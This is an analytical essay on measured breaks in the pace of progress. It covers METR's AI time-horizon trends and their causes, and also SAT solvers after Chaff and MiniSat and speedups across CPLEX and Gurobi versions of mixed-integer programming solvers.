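METR's time horizon measures an AI model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the AI spends. METR estimates this length for each task, then fits a curve for each model that relates its success rate to task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

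METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares doubling times on an old set of tasks and an improved one.

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 old tasks (days) | Doubling time, 228 revised tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

In both columns, growth looks faster when the period starts later. The figures also depend on the tasks. For the period since 2023, the revised set made growth look 26% faster, although most of the models were the same. GPT-4's horizon fell by more than a third and GPT-5's rose by more than half. (The top row is identical partly because METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models.)

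Analysts also disagree about when the horizon trend changed. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, half a year after the trend break in its own index. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically, which puts most of the change in 2025.

Some of the acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with far less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this easier range at about the time of the break. On the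 revised tasks, GPT-4o (May 2024) had a horizon of 5 or 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had one of about an hour.

The scale cannot explain all of the acceleration, because growth stayed fast on the harder part of the scale. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, after 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. Errors in the human completion times seem to matter less. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain estimates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by at most 10%. The check could not rule out the bias that would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

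By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update, used new, harder tasks and found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, which roughly agrees with that estimate. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, compared with 89 in METR's January estimate for models since 2024. Because the tasks differ, the longer doubling time is not evidence of a slowdown, and the new estimate suggests that the faster pace has lasted.

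### Why this is not a break in algorithmic efficiency

None of these tests held compute fixed, so they cannot separate algorithmic progress from growth in compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe the relationship as

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency),

where γ is the sensitivity of the horizon to effective compute. Faster growth on the left can come from either term on the right. It can also come from something the equation leaves out, which is inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question. A model that reasons for longer can score higher with no change in its training. Measured in training compute, that looks like better efficiency, although the user pays for the extra computation with every question.

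*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does estimate training efficiency, with the equation

C = k × ln F + b,

where F is training compute in FLOP and b represents the quality of the algorithms. Because compute and release date rise together, Ho's team estimated k only from models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models gave values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. With that average, b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

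The three generations, used separately, give very different estimates of the yearly efficiency gain: fivefold with the first, fourfold with LLaMA 2 and twentyfold with LLaMA 3.1. The combined uncertainty runs from 1-fold, meaning no improvement, to 50-fold, meaning efficiency doubled every two months. Capability growth is known much more precisely, at 0.55 units a year over the whole period (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

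This uncertainty also applies to the break. The next table converts the slopes before and after April 2024 into efficiency gains, assuming that training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, the pace implied by the paper's averages.

| Value of k | Yearly efficiency gain before the break | Yearly efficiency gain after the break | Change in the pace of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1) | 4.2-fold | 69-fold | 3.0 times as fast |
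| 0.168 (average) | 1.8-fold | 13-fold | 4.4 times as fast |
| 0.20 (LLaMA 2) | 1.3-fold | 7.0-fold | 7.6 times as fast |

The well-measured break of 1.95 in capability becomes a break of 3 to almost 8 in efficiency. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation counts every gain that training compute does not explain as algorithmic progress. If the whole acceleration came from longer reasoning when models answer, the true break in training efficiency would be zero. That is unlikely, since models have to learn to reason at length, and a better way of teaching them is itself an algorithmic advance. We can be fairly confident that capabilities improved faster in 2024, but we can tell very little from the same data about how much algorithmic progress sped up.

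### Reasoning, inference compute or coding tools

Reinforcement learning for reasoning, larger inference budgets and AI coding tools all spread within a short period, much as several possible causes of a break coincided in 2017. Epoch AI says that dividing models into reasoning and non-reasoning ones cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of larger inference budgets, because developers adopted both over the same few months. The two effects may not be fully separable even in principle, since a model gains little from a larger inference budget unless it has learned to use it.

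Both fit the evidence well. The best-predicting curves jump when reasoning models arrive, and the three measures that sped up lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones automatically. A tool that helped researchers with everything would more likely have sped up progress in all fields. The tilt towards mathematics and programming is weaker evidence, though, because Epoch AI had no long series from fields where answers are hard to check.

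AI coding tools fit the timing less well. To affect models released in 2024, they would have had to help researchers in 2023 or early 2024. GPT-4, among the strongest models of 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes. Tools built on it could complete lines of code and write short functions, which may have saved some time, but they could not have taken over much research. It is also hard to explain the September 2024 jump by coding tools, because their help should build up gradually.

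The acceleration may also have a temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. If a laboratory raises that share from 1% to 50% over two years while its total compute grows fourfold a year, its compute for reinforcement learning grows 800-fold. Over the next two years, with total compute growing at the same rate, it can grow at most 32-fold, even if all of it goes to reinforcement learning. The acceleration would then be a long transition to a higher level, though the November 2026 time horizons show no clear sign that it is ending.

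The case that AI tools caused an acceleration is much stronger for a later one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal company data. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of this second speedup to AI doing research. Its baseline is the fast period that followed the 2024 break, so the main effect of AI tools seems to have begun about a year and a half after that break, though they may have made a smaller contribution earlier.

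Outsiders cannot check this explanation properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the pace may at first have picked up for a mixture of reasons. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Only the unreleased models make the change look like a lasting increase in that rate.

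## SAT solving after Chaff and MiniSat

The machine learning series combine the effects of better algorithms, better chips and larger training runs. The effect of algorithms is easier to isolate in SAT solving because researchers have rerun thirty years of solvers on one type of machine. The reruns show a jump with Chaff, a solver from 2001, and a larger, more consistent jump between 2003 and 2005, soon after the release of MiniSat, a short open-source solver. They don't show faster progress after that, even though MiniSat's developers wrote it for other people to modify.

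### How a conflict-driven solver works

A SAT solver looks for values, true or false, that make a logical formula true, or proves that none exist. Take the formula

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or c).

Each bracket is a clause, and every clause must be true. Setting a and c to true satisfies all of them. If we add a fourth clause, (not c), no assignment works, because c must be false, so a and b must also be false, and then the first clause fails. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so trying them all is impractical for large formulas, such as those chip designers use to check their circuits.

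A solver therefore guesses a value for one variable and works out the consequences, a step called propagation. Whenever all but one of the terms in a clause are false, the last one must be true, which may force a value in another clause. If propagation ends in a contradiction, a conflict-driven solver traces which guesses caused it. If it finds, for example, that p and q cannot both be true, it adds the clause (not p or not q), goes back to an earlier guess, and avoids that combination from then on. The solver Grasp introduced this kind of learning in 1996.

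### Three changes in two years

Chaff kept Grasp's basic method but carried it out much faster. Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues noted in *Chaff* (2001) that solvers usually spent more than 90% of their time on propagation. Chaff propagates by watching just two terms in each clause, whereas an obvious alternative is to count the false terms in each clause and update the count whenever another becomes false. As long as neither watched term is false, the clause cannot force anything, so the solver can ignore it. When the solver goes back to an earlier guess, it doesn't have to change the watched terms.

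Chaff also had a new rule for choosing the next guess. Each term has a score that rises when it appears in a newly learned clause, and the solver regularly divides all the scores by a constant, so recent conflicts count most. Moskewicz and colleagues credit this rule with a tenfold improvement on the hardest problems. Overall, they found Chaff 10 to 100 times faster than earlier public solvers on difficult problems. On one set of formulas from processor design, Grasp and another solver, SATO, failed on 19 of the 20 problems tried, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Chaff solved all 100 problems in the set in 52 minutes.

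Faster propagation alone could not have produced a hundredfold gain. If propagation takes 90% of the running time, making it instantaneous would speed up the solver only tenfold. The rest had to come from better or fewer guesses.

MiniSat had a different purpose, which was to be easy to modify. Eén and Sörensson, in *An Extensible SAT-solver* (2003), complained that modifying an existing solver could mean working through ten thousand lines of code. MiniSat had fewer than 600, and they invited readers to download it and add new ideas. It was also fast, but only slightly ahead of its best rival. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 158 of 177, compared with 157 for BerkMin and 147 for zChaff, a version of Chaff.

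The claims about MiniSat's influence are well supported. In *SAT 2022 Test of Time Award*, Biere (2022) recalls writing the solver Limmat to understand Chaff from its paper, and going over the code with Eén in 2002. Eén and Sörensson confirm that they consulted the code of both Limmat and zChaff. Biere calls MiniSat the baseline for many later prize-winning solvers, and organisers ran competition tracks for modified versions of it.

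The third change was regular competition. A first contest took place in 1992, but the present series began in 2002. Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues, who organised some of the contests themselves, say in *The International SAT Solver Competitions* that the contests contributed significantly to the fast progress of solvers. Chaff, the competitions and MiniSat arrived in three successive years, so any of them could have caused a change of pace in the early 2000s.

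### New solvers on an old computer

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared new solvers on an old computer with old solvers on a new one. The old computer, from 1999, had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor. The new one, from 2019, ran at 3 GHz. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
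|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| Siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The three new solvers solved an average of 94 problems each on the old computer, and the three old solvers averaged 80 on the new one. Each group solved 124 problems in total, counting every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have had at least as much impact as better hardware.

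However, a large part of the improvement came from combining new hardware with new algorithms. Old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 problems. New hardware alone adds 27 and new algorithms alone add 41, but together they add 138, so about half of the gain appears only when they are combined. Many of these additional problems may have been too hard to solve within 15 minutes without both improvements.

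Fichte and colleagues also did not check the solvers' answers, some of which were wrong. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) report in *The SAT Museum* that zChaff and Grasp both called one unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, zChaff within 0.1 seconds and without making a single guess. They found nine further discrepancies for the old solvers on the new computer, and seven for the new solvers on another old machine. They call the experiment "bogus" and say that correcting it makes the new solvers look much better.

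Grasp's results look doubtful. It solved only three more problems on a computer with more than six times the clock speed, and on the old computer it solved twice as many as Siege, although it did very badly in Biere and colleagues' own tests. Both results would make sense if Grasp quickly gave wrong answers. But Siege's score of 93 limits how far corrections could widen the gap, unless some of Siege's answers were wrong too.

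Comparing the two teams doesn't show when progress happened, because none of their solvers dates from between 2003 and 2016. An additional run by Fichte and colleagues gives some evidence. MiniSat's 2008 version solved 178 of the 200 problems on the new computer, compared with 93 for Siege, so most of the improvement came within five years. Later solvers had little room left to improve on this set.

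### Thirty years of solvers on one machine

Biere and colleagues collected most of the competition winners since 2002, along with several older solvers, and ran them on identical processors from 2016, giving each solver 5,000 seconds per problem. They wanted to answer a claim by Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, who created Grasp, that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in almost two decades. Biere and colleagues admit a stake in the outcome, since all of them have entered or organised the competitions.

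*The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) has a table of results for problem sets from seven competitions, five of which date from 2019 or later. The last column adds up the results for all seven sets.

| Solver | 2002 problems (of 100) | 2011 problems (of 300) | 2022 problems (of 400) | All seven sets (of 2,400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1, 1992 | 2 | 19 | 14 | 184 |
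| Grasp, 1997 | 3 | 35 | 7 | 94 |
| Chaff, 2001 | 32 | 103 | 47 | 376 |
| BerkMin, 2003 | 48 | 125 | 77 | 476 |
| MiniSat, 2005 | 61 | 153 | 135 | 821 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 67 | 193 | 190 | 1,065 |
| Glucose, 2011 | 75 | 212 | 191 | 1,154 |
| Lingeling, 2014 | 74 | 203 | 205 | 1,203 |
| MapleCOMSPS, 2016 | 74 | 217 | 237 | 1,333 |
| CaDiCaL, 2019 | 76 | 229 | 266 | 1,542 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk, 2022 | 80 | 249 | 281 | 1,665 |

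The total doubled between 2005 and 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of stagnation. Biere and colleagues describe slow improvement in most years, with a jump every three to five years.

Chaff was a large improvement on problems from its own time. It solved 32 of the 2002 problems, while no solver from the 1990s solved more than seven. But on the 2020 and 2021 problems, Chaff solved slightly fewer than the best solver from the 1990s. The pace of progress before Chaff is also unknown, because the collection has only three solvers from before 2001, and the oldest of them solved the most problems in total.

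The jump from 2003 to 2005 appears in all seven sets. The 2005 MiniSat solved between 22% more problems (on the 2011 set) and 156% more (on the 2019 set) than the best solver from 2003. On the 2022 set, MiniSat solved 58 more problems than BerkMin. If BerkMin solved ten that MiniSat missed, MiniSat solved 68 that BerkMin missed, and the standard error of the difference is about √78, or 9, so the gap is well beyond chance.

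### A jump without a lasting acceleration

From Chaff to BerkMin, the total rose by 50 problems a year. It then rose by about 170 a year until the 2005 MiniSat, and by an average of 50 a year over the next 17 years. This looks like a level break.

Like raw accuracy in image recognition, the number of solved problems has to level off near its maximum, which can hide an acceleration. A fairer scale is the logarithm of solved problems divided by unsolved ones. On that scale, progress was 0.14 a year before the jump and 0.09 a year after it, so the pace still did not rise. However, the earlier figure depends on only two solvers. After the jump, the number of solved problems grew by 81 a year from 2005 to 2008, 23 a year from 2008 to 2014, and 58 a year from 2014 to 2022. Progress may therefore have accelerated after MiniSat, but only briefly.

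The jump also probably didn't come from other people modifying MiniSat. Eén and Sörensson wrote the 2005 version themselves. The collection doesn't include the 2003 version, but in their own tests it only matched BerkMin. The first version outsiders could download was therefore probably not much better than its rivals, and the large improvement came from further work by its developers.

Biere and colleagues attribute a jump "around 2006" to preprocessing, which simplifies a formula before the search begins. But most of the 2005 jump seems to have had another cause. In their own data, SatELite-GTI, which combined a preprocessor with MiniSat and won the 2005 competition, solved 814 problems in total, while MiniSat without the preprocessor solved 821.

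Solvers that used MiniSat's code did not improve faster than the series Biere wrote with his own code. Glucose was based on MiniSat, and the MapleSAT solvers were based on Glucose. The best total in this family rose from 1,065 in 2008 to 1,447 in 2019, or 35 a year. The total for Biere's solvers rose from 1,019 in 2009 to 1,542 in 2019, or 52 a year.

This comparison probably understates MiniSat's effect, because Biere could borrow its ideas without using its code. *A Short History on SAT Solver Technology and What is Next?* (Biere, 2007) discusses MiniSat's techniques in detail and explains where Biere's own solver, PicoSAT, differed. Of 100 industrial problems, his solver Limmat solved 20, and PicoSAT, about five years later, solved 78. He was also an unusually successful developer, so his results don't show how others would have fared without MiniSat.

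### What rerunning removes and what it leaves

Running every solver on the same processors removes differences in hardware. Biere and colleagues also removed most differences between compilers by building the solvers with one modern compiler version wherever they had the source code. For BerkMin, Siege and one later solver, they had only the original compiled programs. They wrote nearly 10,000 lines of patches, some of which fixed limits on formula size and faults on 64-bit machines. After that, no two solvers gave contradictory answers on the six problem sets in *The SAT Museum*.

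Measured progress still depends heavily on the choice of problems. Old solvers are tested on formulas their developers never saw, and some fail before they run out of time. On the 2022 problems, Siege stopped without an answer 102 times. Part of the measured progress therefore comes from handling large files, which is useful but has little to do with better search.

New solvers have the opposite advantage, since their developers tune them on past competition problems. The 2022 winner solved more of the 2021 problems than the 2021 winner did (290 to 284), but fewer of the 2022 problems (281 to 284). The 2023 winner solved 285 of the 2023 problems, 53 more than the 2022 winner, but solved fewer than the 2022 winner on every earlier set. Biere and colleagues suspect that teams had submitted test problems that suited their own techniques. If we had only the 2023 problems, we might report a trend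 break that the other six sets contradict.

The time limit can change the ranking too. MapleCOMSPS switches to a different rule for guessing after 2,500 seconds, and on the 2002 problems it then quickly solves many more. A 900-second limit would have hidden that improvement. The number of problems solved also doesn't measure how much computation a new solver saves. Solving ten more problems may reflect a small speed-up if many problems lie just beyond the limit, or a very large one if few do.

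The ranking of solvers also depends on the machine. MapleSat was the best of the three new solvers that Fichte and colleagues tested on the 2019 computer, but the worst of them on the 1999 one. They suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware. Recent solvers probably have a similar advantage on a processor from 2016, so some apparent algorithmic progress may be adaptation to newer chips.

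Progress also depends on what people use a solver for. Biere and colleagues cite a study in which competition winners from 2016 to 2020 had to answer long series of related questions. The winners were no better than MiniSat on nearly all families of problems. In another application of this kind, however, CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a wide margin.

### Was Chaff a tool or an algorithm?

Moskewicz and colleagues attribute Chaff's speed to "efficient engineering of the key steps", which makes Chaff sound like a tool. By watching two terms per clause, Chaff reaches the same deductions as earlier solvers with less work, which resembles what cuDNN does for neural networks. But Chaff skips steps that earlier solvers carried out, whereas cuDNN mostly performs the same arithmetic faster. Chaff's rule for guessing also changes the search itself.

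Other people could also use these ideas without Chaff's code. Biere wrote Limmat from the paper, and it solved 23 of the 2002 problems, compared with Chaff's 32 and Grasp's three. Chaff therefore fits the definition of algorithmic progress. The boundary between algorithmic progress and engineering is not sharp, though, because engineering alone can matter a lot. Biere raised the number of problems PicoSAT solved from 67 to 78 out of 100 by changing only how it stored its lists of watched clauses.

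Whether Chaff counts as a tool or an algorithm determines what the 2001 jump is evidence for. If Chaff is a tool, the jump is a clear case of a level break immediately after a tool release, at least on the problems of its time. If Chaff is an algorithm, the jump is part of the progress that tools are supposed to explain, so counting it as evidence for tools would be circular. The tools to test would then be MiniSat's open code and the competitions, and the relevant evidence would be the pace of progress after 2003, which rose for a few years at most.

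## Linear and integer programming across solver versions

Airlines and factories use linear and integer programming to plan their operations. The developers of CPLEX, a commercial program for solving these problems, could recompile versions going back to 1991, whereas Biere and colleagues had to write thousands of lines of patches to rerun old SAT solvers. In the CPLEX reruns, version 6.5, from 1998, was more than ten times as fast as the version before it. The speedup came largely from mathematics that other people had published over the previous thirty years, so this is a level break caused by implementation. Later versions kept getting faster, but probably at no higher rate than before the jump.

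### Linear programs and whole numbers

In a linear program, the task is to make a weighted sum as large or as small as possible within limits that are also weighted sums. For example:

maximise 5x + 4y subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

The best answer is x = 3 and y = 1.5, which gives 21. If some of the variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft to build, the problem becomes a mixed-integer program. When both variables must be whole, rounding doesn't find the best answer, because rounding y up to 2 breaks the first limit and rounding it down to 1 gives only 19. The best answer is x = 4 and y = 0, which gives 20.

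Solvers usually start by ignoring the requirement that certain variables be whole numbers. If one of these variables comes out as a fraction, such as y = 1.5, they split the problem into one case with y ≤ 1 and another with y ≥ 2, solve both, and split again where necessary. The number of cases can grow exponentially.

A cutting plane can avoid much of this splitting. In the example, adding an eighth of the first limit to a quarter of the second gives x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x and y are whole numbers, their sum must be too, so x + y ≤ 4 must also hold. With that extra limit, the ordinary linear program gives x = 4 and y = 0, and the solver doesn't have to split anything. Ralph Gomory published algorithms of this kind in the 1950s, but commercial solvers hardly used them for the next four decades.

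### Twelve versions on identical machines

In late 2007, Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, ran twelve versions of CPLEX on 1,892 mixed-integer problems from universities and companies. The versions ran from 1.2, released in 1991, to 11.0, released in 2007. He recompiled each one for the same type of computer and allowed 30,000 seconds per problem, a little over eight hours. (His later slides give the number of problems as 1,852.)

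For each pair of successive versions, Bixby took the problems that at least one of the two had solved, divided the older version's time by the newer one's, and calculated the geometric mean of the ratios. If a version ran out of time, he counted its time as 30,000 seconds. Multiplying the eleven averages gave a total speedup of about 29,500-fold. Public benchmarks in 2009 showed that the first version of Gurobi, a rival solver, was about as fast as CPLEX 11.0, and by 2012 Gurobi had become another 16.2 times faster. The combined gain is about 480,000-fold, which is 18.9 doublings in 21 years, or one every 13 months.

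Hernandez and Brown describe this as the fastest measured progress they know of in a related field over such a period. They call it progress in linear programming, although Bixby measured mixed-integer programs. They also point out that he headed Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains. He had co-founded the companies behind both CPLEX and Gurobi.

Machine learning has no series quite like this one. Each solver release has a date and a version number, the test problems stay the same, and old and new versions both return a solution with proof that no better one exists. Even a modest set of problems gives a precise comparison. If speedups on individual problems have a standard deviation of three doublings, 300 problems give an average with a standard error of 0.17 doublings, whereas a tenfold jump is 3.3 doublings.

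People outside the companies can do some of this too. Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* describes an independent series of comparisons with archived results going back to 2002. Researchers have shared a library of test problems, MIPLIB, since 1992, but they have replaced its contents several times as solvers improved, and the selection can favour current programs. For the main benchmark in *MIPLIB 2010*, Koch, Achterberg and colleagues included only problems that at least one solver of the day could solve. They warn that developers tend to tune their programs to problems already known to be solvable.

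### The jump in 1998

The 13-month average hides large differences between releases. Bixby shows all eleven speedups in a chart and gives figures for three of them in the text.

| Upgrade | Speedup | Main reason, according to Bixby |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 2.1 | 3.1 | None given |
| 2.1 to 3.0 (1994) | Nearly 5.5 | The dual simplex method matured |
| 6.0 to 6.5 (1998) | Over 10 | A backlog of published theory |
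| The other eight together | About 170 | Various, averaging 1.9 per release |

These three upgrades accounted for half of the doublings from 1991 to 2007. Version 6.5 alone brought as much as 44 months of progress at the average rate.

Both of the largest jumps drew on old ideas. The dual simplex method, which is good at re-solving a linear program with an added constraint, dates from 1954. For version 6.5, the developers systematically added techniques from three decades of research, including many kinds of cutting planes, ways to simplify a problem before the search, and quick methods for finding good solutions early. Bixby (2020) credits this work to Ed Rothberg and Zonghao Gu, who had recently joined the company. He says they also contributed many new ideas, so the older techniques may not account for the whole jump.

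The companies that sold solvers were slow to adopt the techniques despite evidence that they worked. In the 1980s, two research teams had modified commercial solvers and solved real problems that seemed intractable with the standard method. MINTO, a research program from Georgia Tech, used cutting planes systematically from about 1991. Meanwhile, the companies' own programs became faster only through better computers and better linear programming.

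The timing of the break therefore depends on which solvers the series tracks. Among commercial releases, it falls in 1998. If Bixby had included MINTO and the modified solvers, some of the gain would have appeared years earlier and the jump would have been smaller. The 1998 gain counts as algorithmic progress either way, but much of the invention had happened earlier. In 1998, one team put those inventions into a program that anyone could buy and run with its default settings.

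CPLEX could also have sped up research on integer programming by offering its linear programming code as a library that other programs could call. Earlier commercial solvers were closed systems, which mathematicians found slow and awkward to use inside their own algorithms. The mixed-integer series cannot show whether the library had this effect, because the series starts in 1991 and Bixby dates the library to the first versions of CPLEX, released in 1988.

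### Two ways to compare the same versions

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison by Andrea Lodi that seems to contradict Bixby's. Lodi compared CPLEX 1.2 directly with CPLEX 11.0 on 1,734 problems and found an average speedup of 67.9, compared with Bixby's 29,500. With Lodi's figure, the doubling time over those sixteen years would be 32 months instead of 13.

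Most of the gap probably comes from Bixby's rule of excluding problems that neither of two successive versions solved. The time limit in this invented example is 30,000 seconds.

| Problem | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 seconds | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |
| B | Unsolved | Unsolved | 300 seconds |

From version 1 to version 2, only problem A counts, and the speedup is 100. From version 2 to version 3, the speedup is 1 for A and 100 for B, for a geometric mean of 10. Multiplying the two steps gives 1,000, but comparing versions 1 and 3 directly gives 100 for each problem, and so 100 overall.

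Neither answer is clearly right. Version 1 might have needed ten years to solve B, in which case even 1,000 is too low. Hernandez and Brown argue that the time limit makes Bixby's estimate conservative, because weak early solvers reached it more often and so appear faster than they were. The limit does have that effect, but dropping unsolved problems raises the total, and we don't know which effect is larger. CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15% of the problems in Lodi's test, so its true running time is unknown for most of them. Bixby calls the 29,500-fold total a projection.

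The figure for version 6.5 comes from comparing two neighbouring versions directly, not from multiplying several speedups together, but it may still be somewhat high for a typical problem. An earlier study by Bixby and his co-workers, cited by Koch and colleagues, found a 12-fold speedup from CPLEX 5.0 to CPLEX 8.0 on 758 problems. That range includes several releases besides 6.5, so either the others contributed very little or the gain from 6.5 was well below tenfold on those problems.

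### Did later versions improve faster?

If CPLEX 6.5 had also raised the rate of progress, later releases should have brought more doublings a year than earlier ones. Bixby's figures allow a rough estimate that leaves out the 1998 jump itself. Before the jump, versions 2.1 and 3.0 brought 4.1 doublings, plus whatever versions 4.0 and 5.0 added. (Bixby thinks version 6.0 may have added nothing.) The remaining doublings came in the nine years after the jump. By this estimate, progress was faster after 1998 only if versions 4.0 and 5.0 together brought less than a 1.9-fold speedup, or about 1.4-fold each. The smaller releases averaged 1.9-fold each, so a slowdown is more likely than an acceleration.

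Other comparisons also point to a slowdown. The 12-fold gain from 1997 to 2002 equals a doubling every 17 months. In a study of the next ten years cited by Koch and colleagues, Achterberg and Wunderling found that CPLEX 12.5 was 4.71 times as fast as version 8.0 on 2,928 problems, a doubling every 54 months. On problems that were difficult for version 8.0, the speedup was 78.6-fold, a doubling every 19 months.

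That higher figure is partly a result of how the problems were chosen. Reordering a problem's rows and columns can greatly change a solver's running time without changing the mathematics. Selecting problems that took version 8.0 a long time therefore includes some on which it just happened to run slowly, and almost any other program would look better on those. But the average over all problems is also biased, because it includes many easy ones with little room for improvement and because version 8.0 ran out of time on 732 problems, compared with 87 for version 12.5.

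Gurobi's early versions seem to have improved faster. The 16.2-fold gain from 2009 to 2012 is a doubling about every nine months. Bixby later lowered that estimate twice, in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015) and in the 2017 version of the same slides.

| Gurobi upgrade | Speedup in the 2015 slides | Speedup in the 2017 slides |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
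| 2.0 to 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4.0 to 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 5.0 to 6.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | – | 2.5 |
| 1.0 to 5.0 in total | 12.8 | 9.3 |

The software had not changed, but the estimated gain from version 1.0 to version 5.0 fell from 16.2 to 9.3. The slides do not explain why. A new release may improve most on the problems its developers were working on at the time, so that its advantage shrinks as the company collects other problems. The latest gain in any such series, like the 2.5 for version 7.0, would then tend to be too high, making progress seem to speed up at the end.

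The early Gurobi gains may also have more to do with people than with software. Rothberg and Gu left CPLEX to found Gurobi with Bixby in 2008. *MIPLIB 2010* reports a 55,000-fold total speedup for CPLEX from version 1.2 to version 12.2, only about 1.9 times the figure for version 11.0 three years earlier. If the same few developers were responsible for both the 1998 jump and Gurobi's fast start, a series of speedups for either product partly reflects where they worked.

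More recent figures come mostly from advertising. Gurobi reports a 92-fold improvement since version 1.1, roughly twice the 43-fold gain that Bixby reported in 2017 for version 7.0. FICO reports that its Xpress solver has become up to 5.7 times faster on mixed-integer problems since 2020, but that is the most favourable result. Neither figure is evidence that progress has sped up.

### Problems that old solvers never finish

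Koch and colleagues avoided relying on one company by comparing the leading solvers from around 2001 with those from around 2020. For each problem, they took the fastest solver from each period and ran both on the same modern computer.

| Source of the speedup | Linear programs | Mixed-integer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 9-fold | 50-fold |
| Hardware | 20-fold | 20-fold |
| Total | 180-fold | 1,000-fold |

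A 50-fold speedup over twenty years is a doubling every 43 months, and a 9-fold speedup is a doubling every 76 months. The hardware estimate comes from running old code on a Pentium III from about 2001 and on the modern machine. The speedup from hardware varied from 7-fold to more than 45-fold, depending on the problem and on how busy the other processor cores were.

Hardware and algorithmic gains overlap somewhat more than the table suggests. The new solvers could use eight processor cores, while the old ones mostly ran on one. Some of the 50-fold gain therefore comes from the new solvers' ability to use hardware that the old ones had to leave idle. Koch and colleagues count this part as algorithmic, which is defensible, but another analyst could attribute some of it to hardware.

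The 50-fold average covers only the 105 of 339 mixed-integer problems that both generations of solvers solved within 24 hours. In the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, 149 of 240 problems remained unsolved after every old solver had run for 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers solved them in an average of 104 seconds. Because the researchers stopped the old solvers after a day, the 830-fold ratio between a day and 104 seconds does not measure the speedup.

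Koch and colleagues show how much such choices can change the result. The speedups below all come from the same solvers on the 2017 problems, but the columns differ in the time assigned to a problem that a solver failed to finish.

| Time limit | Counted as the limit | Counted as 10 times the limit | Counted as 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

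If the old solvers never finish a share p of the problems, multiplying the time limit by r multiplies the geometric mean speedup by rᵖ. With p = 0.62 and a limit 24 times as long, the speedup rises about sevenfold without any change in the programs. This accounts for most of the rise from 37 to 335. The rest comes from problems that the old solvers took between 1 and 24 hours to finish.

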